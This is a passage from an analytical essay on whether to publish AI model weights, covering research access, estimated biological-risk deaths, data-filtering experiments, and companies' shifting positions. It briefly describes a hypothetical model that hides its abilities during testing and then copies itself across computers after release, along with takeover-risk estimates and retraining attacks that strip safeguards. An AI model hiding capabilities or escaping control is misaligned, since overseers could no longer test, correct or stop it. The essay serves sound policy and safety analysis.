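Millidge's decree would have stopped all releases, which most supporters of restriction did not want. Seger and colleagues had proposed withholding only highly capable models, so the research argument counts against their proposal only if scientists need those models in particular.

There is some evidence that safety researchers make little use of the largest open-weight models. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion of open weights, one commenter had looked for safety research that used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and found very little. Researchers were using much smaller models, such as an 8-billion-weight version of R1. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, agreed that the value of further large releases was uncertain. But he said that people did use Llama 70B and that he expected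 them to move to somewhat larger models, which could come fairly close to the best.

Cost probably explains part of this pattern, and tools for handling large models will improve, as the commenter also expected. But the existing open models will remain available whatever governments decide, so a halt today would leave researchers much better equipped than Millidge's decree would have. The strongest case for publishing a new model is that it behaves in ways older ones do not. For example, a weak model may be unable to deceive its testers convincingly, which limits what anyone can learn from it about deception.

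Millidge considered a similar objection, that studying GPT-2 might be enough to solve alignment. He doubted it but conceded that, if everyone could coordinate, it would probably be best to pause at about GPT-3's level and learn as much as possible before going further. He blamed the big companies, not open-source developers, for making such a pause impossible.

The other possible substitute is vetted access, one of the alternatives that Seger and colleagues discussed in 2023. A company can let approved researchers retrain a model through its API, as in the experiment with insecure code, or give them access to a version that doesn't refuse requests. It could also let them inspect the model's internal calculations on the company's computers. The company would keep control of the weights, and a small institute might find this cheaper than running the model itself.

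Vetted access would suit a study with a fixed plan and a known team better than the students and hobbyists Millidge had in mind. The company also sets the terms, as OpenAI did with its GPT-2 partners. Even a neutral body that chose the researchers would have to turn most applicants away if places were few.

In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) mentions a compromise called split deployment, in which a developer publishes some layers of a model and runs the others on its own computers behind an API. Researchers would get part of the model to study, and the developer could still cut off misuse. He lists security, efficiency and competitiveness as unsolved problems.

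### Greenblatt's estimate

In June 2025, a month after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* that publishing the weights of a model that could substantially help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Supporters of openness rarely make such a concession, but Greenblatt still thought the benefits would probably be larger.

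Most of the expected deaths come from a small increase in the chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt put the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year and used COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, as the model. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 with pandemics of that size would take an increase of about 0.33%. Some pandemics could be far worse than COVID-19, though, and Greenblatt also worried that one well-publicised attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do.

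He compared this with a world in which nobody had published such a model and closed models had strong safeguards. The release would add fewer deaths if the baseline were less safe.

Greenblatt acknowledged that the estimate is little more than an informed guess. He wrote that it was similar to what relevant experts believed, and that he knew of more formal models based on expert surveys that were not yet public. One commenter thought 0.1% too low. Another pointed out that terrorists could already do great damage cheaply and rarely try. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential attackers reduces the risk substantially, but he did not think anyone could be confident that nobody with some competence would try. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum calculated that epidemics since 1900 had killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year. That is about 2.4 million people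 a year at the 2025 population, so 100,000 deaths would add roughly 4%.

Greenblatt then valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the cost of 100,000 deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that publishing the weights, instead of offering the model only as a service, would add that much to the economy. So he thought the release would be a mistake, judged only by its ordinary benefits and harms.

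Greenblatt's conclusion changed when he also considered the danger of AI takeover. He put the chance that AI systems take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, from takeover and other causes. Open weights could reduce these deaths by helping safety researchers outside the companies and by showing the public what AI can do. He thought public awareness would also reduce the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power.

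A calculation that Greenblatt did not make shows why this matters. Twenty per cent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion. If a release lowered that expected toll by one part in 16,000, it would save as many lives as the model was expected to take in a year. Someone who accepts his figures could therefore support the release while believing that open weights help only very slightly. If they thought the chance of takeover was a thousand times smaller, open weights would have to help a great deal, and they would probably oppose the release.

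Greenblatt could expect good consequences from such a release and still object to a company choosing it. He called it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and said he would not campaign for one. He thought a company that published such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

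He also advised people worried about takeover not to campaign against these releases, because the releases probably helped their cause and opposing them would antagonize the many people who like open models. He recommended instead that they press companies to keep their published safety commitments, test honestly, and filter virology out of the training data. He wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders and customers much more carefully, which he thought could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. If he is right, the 100,000 deaths would result largely from weak screening, and governments could reduce them without deciding whether to allow the release of weights.

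### Do open weights also increase the larger risks?

Greenblatt's argument depends on publishing weights slightly lowering a very large risk, the chance of takeover. If publishing them instead raised that chance by the same tiny proportion, this would add to the release's other harms. Publishing weights could raise the chance of takeover in several ways.

The most familiar objection is that publishing weights speeds up AI progress in general, leaving less time for safety work. Outsiders can build on the weights, and competitors can learn from how a model was designed. Greenblatt counted this against open weights. He also opposed releases that would reveal substantial technical advances unknown to rivals, though he thought most companies leaked too much for this to be decisive. More speculatively, he mentioned that open models might slow progress by cutting the largest companies' profits.

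Millidge replied that a ban would hurt alignment more than it would slow capabilities. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train better models and can do so on closed systems. Most product developers need only an API, but researchers who study or control a model's internals usually need the weights. This seems right about who depends on weights, but it doesn't show how large either effect is. Chinese developers have since turned open models into a major commercial business, so it is harder to dismiss the contribution of open weights to capabilities than it was in 2023.

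Commenters on Greenblatt's post added that a surge of biological attacks might damage society's ability to make good decisions just when it needed them, and that a government unable to train a leading model from scratch, such as North Korea's, might still be able to retrain one. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours open source by default and credits it with progress in interpretability. But it warns that attack may outpace defence in the long run, because infrastructure is much easier to strengthen than human bodies. The thread treats a hostile state gaining the ability to kill billions as a more central worry than terrorists.

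Publishing a model's weights also leaves fewer ways to control it if it turns out to be misaligned. Another commenter described a model that hides its abilities during testing and, once published, copies itself from computer to computer.

Concentrated power is the other large risk in this argument, and the disagreement about it is mostly over what a safe world looks like. Some alignment researchers have hoped that one well-intentioned developer would get far enough ahead to keep everyone else safe. Millidge doubted that any company would be both competent and trustworthy enough to do this, and he thought AI would develop too gradually for anyone to gain such a lead. Casper said in his 2025 talk that open models spread power and influence and make safety research possible, and that it was hard to overstate how beneficial this was. He also called for much more work on their dangers.

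Both Millidge and Greenblatt set limits. Millidge's case applied while open models trailed the leading companies by "a significant margin", and he would reverse his position if open models led the frontier or if someone published agents that could escape their users and survive on the internet. He did not say how many months make a significant margin, so it is unclear whether the roughly four-month lag CAISI measured in hacking would satisfy him. Greenblatt would probably oppose publishing models that could speed up AI research by around half, copy and maintain themselves without help, or greatly accelerate the development of new biological weapons, but he might favour publishing highly capable models if researchers had largely solved misalignment.

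### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

One argument against open weights is that anyone can remove the safeguards. Developers could answer it by building safeguards that survive modification, but those added after the main training have held up poorly. Casper said the best of them withstand between a few dozen and a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget something.

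In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tried to stop a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. The original idea came from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had signed Mozilla's statement in favour of openness.

The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats. A simple search passed every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. The strict filter deleted the rest. A gentler version used a second program to read the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restore those it judged harmless, which cut deletions at that stage from 9.4% to 5%. This second check used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

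O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They tested them on public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone and wrote a second version that did not show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

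To imitate an attacker, the researchers then retrained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still had little of the knowledge in that kind of text. The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its processing of a harmful subject.

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
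|---|---|---|
| Retraining on related biology | Held for 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text | Held | Failed quickly |
| Supplying a passage that contains the answer | Failed | Held |
| Retraining on biology and supplying the passage | Failed | Failed |

The second row matters for honest users who adapt a model to their own work. A model with both defences did better against several attacks, but it too failed against the combined attack in the last row.

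A filtered model can still read and reason, so it can use dangerous information that someone gives it, and an attacker could connect it to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues replied that such a model would give limited help, since the attacker could have searched directly. Their reply underrates what a good tutor adds to a search engine, especially when the reader can't tell which of several technical papers is relevant.

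They also tried training the model on deliberately false biology. This often raised its scores on the test, perhaps because the false documents still made it familiar with the subject.

### How much protection filtering gives

The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They expected good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The dataset and test they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. They did not know how much of it an attacker would need.

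Greenblatt guessed that filtering or robust unlearning might cut the risk from amateurs two- or threefold, which would lower his own estimate to between 33,000 and 50,000 expected deaths a year. But one skilled person could restore the missing knowledge and put the altered model online, as people already do with models whose refusals they have removed. The defence therefore has to stop the most capable person who is willing to share. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with millions of dollars. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* accepts that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make retraining burdensome.

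The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small and weak for their size, and the researchers stopped training them once they passed 50% on the biology test. They could not show that the result holds for a model hundreds of times larger, which might piece the missing facts together from harmless ones. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss seems to have achieved little. The two results are hard to compare because developers rarely say how much they removed or how. Even when filtering works, it can remove virology that a vaccine researcher may want.

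Modular training might avoid that drawback. A developer would keep the data but try to train the model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in a separate part of the weights. It could then publish the model without that part and reserve the complete version for vetted users. The separation would have to be thorough, because an attacker could use any knowledge that spread into the published part to rebuild the rest. The published model would need to withstand the same retraining attacks as a filtered one, and it could still use a passage on the subject that someone supplied.

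Even a perfect version of either method would protect against only some harms. Filtering seems to work best on precise knowledge from a whole scientific field, while attempts to filter out a tendency, such as writing abuse, have often failed. *Open Technical Problems* leaves open whether filtering could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. GLM-5.3 caused more alarm than any other open-weight model in 2026 because of its hacking ability.

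## What did the two sides still disagree about in July 2026?

While US officials considered restricting Chinese models, 25 organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website. He agreed with much of the letter and opposed a ban, but doubted that openness makes AI safer.

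| Claim | Signatories | Amodei | Disagreement | Measurement that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Small firms and universities can build on models they could not afford to train | Agrees | None | What these users would pay, or go without, if they had only closed models |
| Competition | Rivalry cuts costs and spreads the gains | Agrees for some uses | Slight, empirical | Prices for each kind of task before and after a strong open release |
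| Customer control | Customers keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier | Agrees | None | Cost and time of changing supplier |
| Safeguards from many hands | Outsiders find flaws and develop protections | Thinks the opposite at least as likely | Empirical | Share of copies in use that get a fix, and the cost of undoing it |
| Help to defenders | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Thinks attackers may gain more | Empirical | Damage in trials where both sides have the same model |
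| Single points of failure | A few closed models concentrate failures and power | Stresses that nobody can monitor or withdraw published weights | Empirical and value | Harm from failures of closed services, compared with harm from weights nobody could recall |
| Distillation | A normal technique, so laws should target only unlawful copying | Agrees on targeted laws, wants a crackdown on large operations | Mostly agreement, some value | How much ability a model loses if its developer trains it without a rival's outputs |
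| Bans | Oppose them | Opposes a ban on open models as a category | None on a general ban | How many attackers a ban on business use would stop |
| Mandatory testing | Want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" | Wants tests before release for all sufficiently capable models | Mostly value | How well tests predict later harm, and how long they delay releases |

### The points of agreement

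Amodei called open-weight models "a public good" if they lack dangerous capabilities, but the best open models may soon have them. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

The two sides also had different reasons for opposing a ban. The signatories wanted American businesses to be free to use cheap, adaptable models. Amodei argued that a ban on business use would not stop the attackers he worried about, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, possibly in secret. Whether anyone publishes weights does not affect that danger, so he wanted tighter controls on chips. The signatories wrote that American leadership should be judged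 by how widely a strong open ecosystem spreads rather than by one leading model, while Amodei cared more about who has the most powerful model.

Both sides accepted that developers legitimately train models on other models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of collecting 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). These figures average about 670 and 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach over time. That may help explain why, as Amodei conceded, companies often identify such accounts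 only after much of the copying has happened.

Amodei thought distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. The accused companies could test this by training a model with and without Claude's outputs, but they have no reason to publish the result. Even a clear result would not settle how much a company may learn from a competitor's product before it counts as theft.

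The signatories worried about single points of failure, and a recent example was the June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone. Constantin (2026) observed in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic's argument at the time was much the same as the letter's. Researchers could count such interruptions, but the count would not resolve objections to concentrated power in itself.

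### Can many hands make a model safer?

The signatories compared AI with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Amodei responded to a stronger claim, that open weights *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop. Neither side offered figures, and both acknowledged that they might be wrong.

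The comparison holds for some flaws but not others. If a malicious web page can trick a model into revealing its user's passwords, the user wants that flaw fixed and will install a corrected version, as with a browser. But if the flaw is that the model helps people write malware, the person who would have to install the correction benefits from the flaw. Even if outsiders found both flaws equally quickly, the second fix wouldn't reach the copies being used to write malware.

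Outsiders can also develop protections that are built into a model before release, which don't depend on users installing a later fix. EleutherAI, which signed the letter, had done this by filtering training data. Amodei called modular training, which Anthropic had studied with the company AE Studio, a promising method.

### Defence against hacking

The signatories' argument that open models help defenders is most persuasive in computer security. Closed models' safeguards had just blocked Hugging Face's investigators, who turned to an open model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that a provider's safeguards constrain people who comply and hardly affect a state, an insider or a laboratory that switches them off. This is right about those attackers but less convincing about ordinary criminals, since Anthropic found very little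 misuse of its most heavily protected models.

The signatories asked for "comparable" capabilities, but equal access may not be enough for defenders. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger thezvi called a situation in which attackers and defenders have the same model the bad scenario, though not the worst one, and wanted defenders to have a better model. Project Glasswing gives that advantage only to invited partners, so the practical choice is partly between a large advantage for a few defenders and rough equality with attackers for all of them.

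Evaluators could test this choice by adding live defenders to the simulated networks they already use. Some defenders would have the same open model as the attackers, others a better closed model, and others a closed model that refuses much of their work. The evaluators would then count the successful break-ins and measure how long each lasted.

### Amodei's biology example

Amodei worried that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed and supplied COVID-19 vaccines.

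One programmer can fix a software flaw and send the fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. A vaccine has to pass trials, and then factories must make doses and health workers deliver them. Companies designed the first COVID-19 vaccines within weeks, but regulators authorised them only towards the end of 2020, and supplying the world took well over another year.

The difference can be written as a simple formula:

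**Time exposed = D − A − L**

D is the time defenders need, after getting a model, to protect most people. A is the time attackers need to use the same model for an attack, and L is any head start defenders have. If D − A − L is negative, defenders finish first and the time exposed is zero. All the numbers below are invented.

| Weakness | A | D | Exposed if both get the model at once | Exposed if defenders get it 120 days earlier |
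|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 10 days | 7 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| Hospital equipment that is hard to update | 10 days | 100 days | 90 days | 0 days |
| Human bodies and an engineered virus | 200 days | 900 days | 700 days | 580 days |

In the first row, open release does no damage and gives everyone a better tool for finding flaws. In the third, attackers get what they need from an open release long before defenders can finish using it. The second row shows that the important difference is how quickly people can repair what is under attack, and that some computer systems are closer to biology than to a browser in this respect.

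The third row also weakens one argument for delay. A four-month head start protects the hospital completely but removes only about a sixth of the exposure to the virus. If a model really had this ability, a short staged release would achieve little, and the developer would have to remove the ability or withhold the weights for years.

A better model could speed up both sides without closing the gap. If research takes 100 of the defenders' 900 days, and trials, manufacturing and delivery take the rest, a model that made research ten times faster would save only 90 days. An amateur who could never have built the weapon alone might manage it in 200 days with the model's help.

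Several things would have to be true for Amodei's example to hold:

- The model would have to remove an obstacle that actually stops attackers. The 2025 laboratory trial with beginners left this open.
- Attackers would have to be able to get the materials despite any screening of DNA orders.
- Defenders would have to be unable to prepare. Vaccines against an unknown virus are slow, but governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation and monitor for outbreaks beforehand.
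- Attackers would have to lack an equivalent source of help, such as an older open model.

Laboratory trials can test the first condition, and test orders to DNA companies can partly check the second. The third depends on what governments spend. Amodei wanted pre-release testing to answer such questions, and he did not claim that evidence from biology proves openness harmful in every field.

Alexander agrees that much of the danger is real but opposes an immediate ban. He expects AI to double the effectiveness of a biological attack before it multiplies it a thousandfold, so he thinks a small attack that killed one or two people would prompt governments to act in time. He acknowledges the best objection, that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may try an attack between those two points. If people make one serious attempt every two years on average, and AI takes one year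 to get from the first point to the second, the chance of at least one attempt in that year is about 39%. If AI also raised the average to two attempts a year, which is closer to what Alexander expects, the chance would be about 86%.

His argument works better for anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, than for a contagious virus. An outbreak of such a virus might cause no deaths or a great many, with little in between. Governments that reacted to a first attack could also stop only new releases, not the use of weights already released.

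### Mandatory testing

The signatories wanted protections tied to harms that are real and demonstrated, but the letter leaves open what counts as demonstrated. Amodei could accept the same rule if it is enough for testers to retrain a model and show what it can do. If there must be victims first, the rule would apply only after the weights were public. A company could sign the letter with either meaning in mind.

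OpenAI signed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he was open to mandatory testing before deployment, though the "right version matters a lot" (thezvi, *AI #179 Part 2*). David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, mocked Amodei's proposal as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

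The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* argues that mandatory testing and a crackdown on distillation could significantly restrict open models without banning them. This is plausible, even though Amodei wanted the same tests for open and closed models and supported exempting less capable models made by start-ups and universities. As with SB 1047, an open-weight developer could not rely on filters and monitoring to make up for a bad test result. Whether that is unfair depends on whether a rule should treat developers alike or allow the same level of danger from every model.

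Amodei also said that testing would have to be global to be effective, which requires China's agreement. He thought China might agree to testing for biological weapons because it would be protecting itself too. If China does not agree, a mandatory test would mostly bind American developers.

### Who signed

The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Mozilla. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reported that day that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the main American sellers of closed models, were missing. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios. On 30 July, Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) still described Amazon as standing aside, but Amazon signed soon afterwards.

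Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 273 signatories in its final list, dated 3 August, up from the 235 that Willison (2026) counted a day earlier in *Open letters about AI development*. Most are companies, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic and Apple are not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers whose models started the argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Open Source Initiative, whose staff signed Mozilla's statement in 2023, are also absent.

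Signing did not commit anyone to publish a model. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance* says, without naming a source, that OpenAI was reportedly still lobbying against open weights. On 28 July, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on controlling the speed of automated AI development. A person could consistently sign both letters, because slowing the most advanced research does not require restricting weaker models that people can download.

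### Who gains

Besides selling chips, Nvidia has committed $26 billion to building its own open models, according to Il Foglio. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes other motives, including Replit's interest in cheaper models for its programming service and OpenAI's possible fear of officials deciding which models companies may offer. Meta also has an interest in open models, but it had kept its own Muse Spark closed, citing security.

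Anthropic loses business to cheap rivals that it accuses of copying Claude. Amodei admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he denied that this was his aim. The chip controls he prefers would put much of the cost on Nvidia. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called China a potential $50 billion market for one type of chip.

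Anthropic profits from caution and Nvidia sells chips. These interests help explain who spoke and which points they stressed, but they don't make anyone's claims true or false. They are more useful for deciding which claims to check first. Amodei's rejection of a ban that would have helped his company deserves some extra credit, as does the signatories' admission that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, because neither statement served the interests of those who made it. Each side also makes a claim that suits it, one that openness strengthens defence and the other that it may favour attackers. People who sell neither models nor chips need to test both.

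## Who changed position, and was it the evidence that moved them?

The companies, researchers and campaigners in this dispute have argued for more than three years, so their earlier and later statements can be compared. New evidence appeared during that time, but so did new rivals, products and jobs. OpenAI reversed its policy after DeepSeek's success and before it had tested gpt-oss, and the US government's priorities shifted once the best open models were Chinese. Millidge, an alignment researcher, attributed his change of position to the research that needs weights.

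### How to tell whether evidence moved someone

It is reasonable to think that evidence changed a party's position if the party cited a specific result, the result came before the decision, and a different result would have led to a different decision. Outsiders can look up what a company cited and when it decided. They rarely know what it would have decided if the results had been different, unless it published a threshold beforehand.

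They can also ask whether the change suited the party. Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to follow its interest or the evidence. If it follows its interest, its changes suit it 90% of the time. If it follows the evidence, they suit it 50% of the time, because evidence can point either way. After one change that suits the company, the probability that it follows its interest is:

**(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 64%**

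After one change that hurts the company, the same calculation with 0.1 in place of 0.9 gives about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a change that hurts the company is much more informative than one that helps it. Neither kind of change proves a motive, and the evidence may support the position that benefits the company.

People can keep their position without ignoring the evidence. They may defend publication as a right, which doesn't depend on test scores, or their forecast may be coming true.

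### Meta

Meta has changed course more often than anyone else in the dispute. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. But that April he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing its models if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing it seemed irresponsible.

On 30 July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because AI far more capable than people "will raise novel safety concerns". This was a forecast, and although he mentioned "glimpses" of Meta's systems improving themselves, he cited no test. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took the essay as a sign that Meta might publish less, but a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company's position was "unchanged". Both readings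 are defensible given what Zuckerberg had said in April 2024.

Meta's business had changed a lot by then. Developers received Llama 4 badly that spring, which forced a change of strategy, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. In June Zuckerberg set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, after Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Wang's company, Scale AI. The new team began to focus on proprietary models that Meta could charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. This weakened one of Zuckerberg's 2024 reasons for openness, which was that Meta did not sell access to its models.

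Meta released the new division's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept it closed. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) called this a break with the Llama tradition. Meta's shares rose 6% that day, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), though investors may have liked the model rather than the decision to keep it closed. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reports that Meta cited safety concerns for withholding the weights.

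Four months later Zuckerberg published another long essay, and Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others discuss. He also presented the release as a continuation, writing in the essay that "Meta continues to be strongly supportive of open source, including open source AI models" (quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). He said Meta was resuming open releases because its new division was up and running, which is a reason about Meta's organisation rather than about evidence of risk.

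Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggests commercial reasons. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, it needed to reassure investors, and it could cite its openness when seeking support from users and the government. Six days before the essay appeared, federal officials had told companies that their new tests would not cover open-weight models. Glimmer was a cautious start, because Meta had trained it on the outputs of Muse Spark, which was still closed.

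Zuckerberg had already raised the fear of concentrated power in the 2024 essay, so in 2026 he seems to have given an old argument more weight. The events in between could support him or count against him. Hacking with AI had become a practical problem, which favours caution, but the most dramatic case, the break-in at Hugging Face, involved closed models.

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark itself. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the 816-billion-weight model as built for programming and long autonomous tasks. Meta wrote that it had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that "it met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

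This is the closest Meta came to citing evidence as its reason, but the evidence has limits. Zuckerberg had promised the release in August, so the tests could have delayed or stopped it but did not prompt it. Meta published detailed results with the model but had not yet published its full evaluation report. The extra safety training is also a weak reason for confidence, because a recent preprint found that no current method withstands every form of tampering, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

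Meta could have made the better argument that releasing the weights of Muse Spark would probably have added less danger in October than in April, because Moonshot AI had published Kimi K3 and Z.AI had published GLM-5.3 in between. A company that decided by marginal risk could have withheld the model in April and released it in October without contradicting itself. Meta did not give this reasoning in its October announcement.

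In July 2026, the technology writer M.G. Siegler argued that one supporter of openness would probably take a very different view if it were at the frontier. That explanation only partly fits Meta, which trailed its rivals both in 2024, when it published its best model, and in April 2026, when it withheld its best model. The prospect of charging for access better explains the closure, but Meta still planned to sell paid versions when it returned to open releases. No single commercial motive explains every step, and only people inside the company know how much the safety concerns mattered in April.

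Meta does not appear to have made any of these changes against its interest. The closest to an exception is Zuckerberg's promise to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models meet them, which could stop a release he wants. But he controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors.

### Anthropic

Amodei wrote in July 2026 that he had held his positions "consistently for many years", and his earlier statements mostly support this. In July 2023 he told Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee that open source was good for most of science and for smaller AI models, but that the growth of open models was heading somewhere very dangerous. In a July 2025 podcast with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he called whether a rival's model was open "a red herring", because what mattered was how good the model was.

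A year later Anthropic published his reply to the letter on open weights. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Nobody seems to have produced a statement that contradicts this. Anthropic's cautious support for SB 1047 comes closest, but that bill applied to closed models too.

He has changed how he ranks his reasons. His 2023 Senate testimony is best known for its forecast about biological weapons. In 2026 he ranked misuse, together with AI that does not do what its developers intend, as his "secondary concern", behind the danger of an authoritarian government having the most powerful models. This ranking fits the "red herring" remark, but its emphasis differs from that of the testimony.

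Amodei also wrote that the risk of open models was "something that should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". That is more open-minded than his colleague Princen's claim that open-weight models carry more risk by definition. Anthropic can't consistently hold both views unless Princen meant only that the developer loses control.

Evidence does not seem to have changed Anthropic's conclusion, and there was little reason for it to. The company had predicted that open models would become dangerous, and by September 2026 it was publishing tests in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks. Its caution about open weights also suits its business, so the cases in which it gave something up are better evidence of its motives. It rejected a ban on Chinese models that would have protected it from cheaper competitors, and it restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders though it could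 have sold it more widely. The restriction is the stronger evidence because it cost revenue immediately, whereas a ban might never have passed.

Anthropic has changed more in its policy on its own models. The version it adopted in February 2026 no longer committed it to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic said it made the change because of what competitors were doing, not because it had found its models less dangerous than it had thought.

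### Z.AI

Z.AI is the clearest example of a company that changed what it did because of a measurement. After measuring GLM-5.3's hacking ability, it cited that ability as its reason for delaying the release of the model's weights by two weeks, and used the time to test the model further and strengthen its safeguards. Nobody seems to have reported that it held back the weights of the earlier GLM-5.2 for safety tests.

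There is less sign that evidence drove the decision to publish. Z.AI fixed the length of the delay in advance, which suggests it expected the tests to improve the release rather than determine whether it would happen. It also admitted it could not control how people used the weights afterwards. Anthropic's researchers later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their attempts, so the two-week delay did not produce protections that held.

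Z.AI's main argument for going ahead was about defence. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote on X, adding that there must also be an "open shield". Axios reported that Z.AI launched a website listing more than 2,400 flaws its models had found, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan the code of open-source projects. These services are useful, and outsiders can check them by counting how many of the flaws have been fixed. But Z.AI could have offered the scans without publishing the weights. It needs another argument for publication, and Hugging Face's experience provides part of one.

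Z.AI had also specifically trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, so it had partly created the danger that led it to delay the release. It is hard to judge whether the delay went against the company's interest. It postponed Z.AI's most important product by only two weeks, and the announcement advertised the model's capabilities to potential customers. Washington was considering rules for open models at the time, so a show of caution may have helped there as well. It is unclear from the public record how much these motives, rather than a sincere wish to give defenders a head start, explain the delay.

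Zuckerberg had warned a few days before that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. A Chinese company then voluntarily delayed a release by half a month. This is only one case, but it weakens the assumption that Chinese developers would never wait.

### Elizabeth Seger

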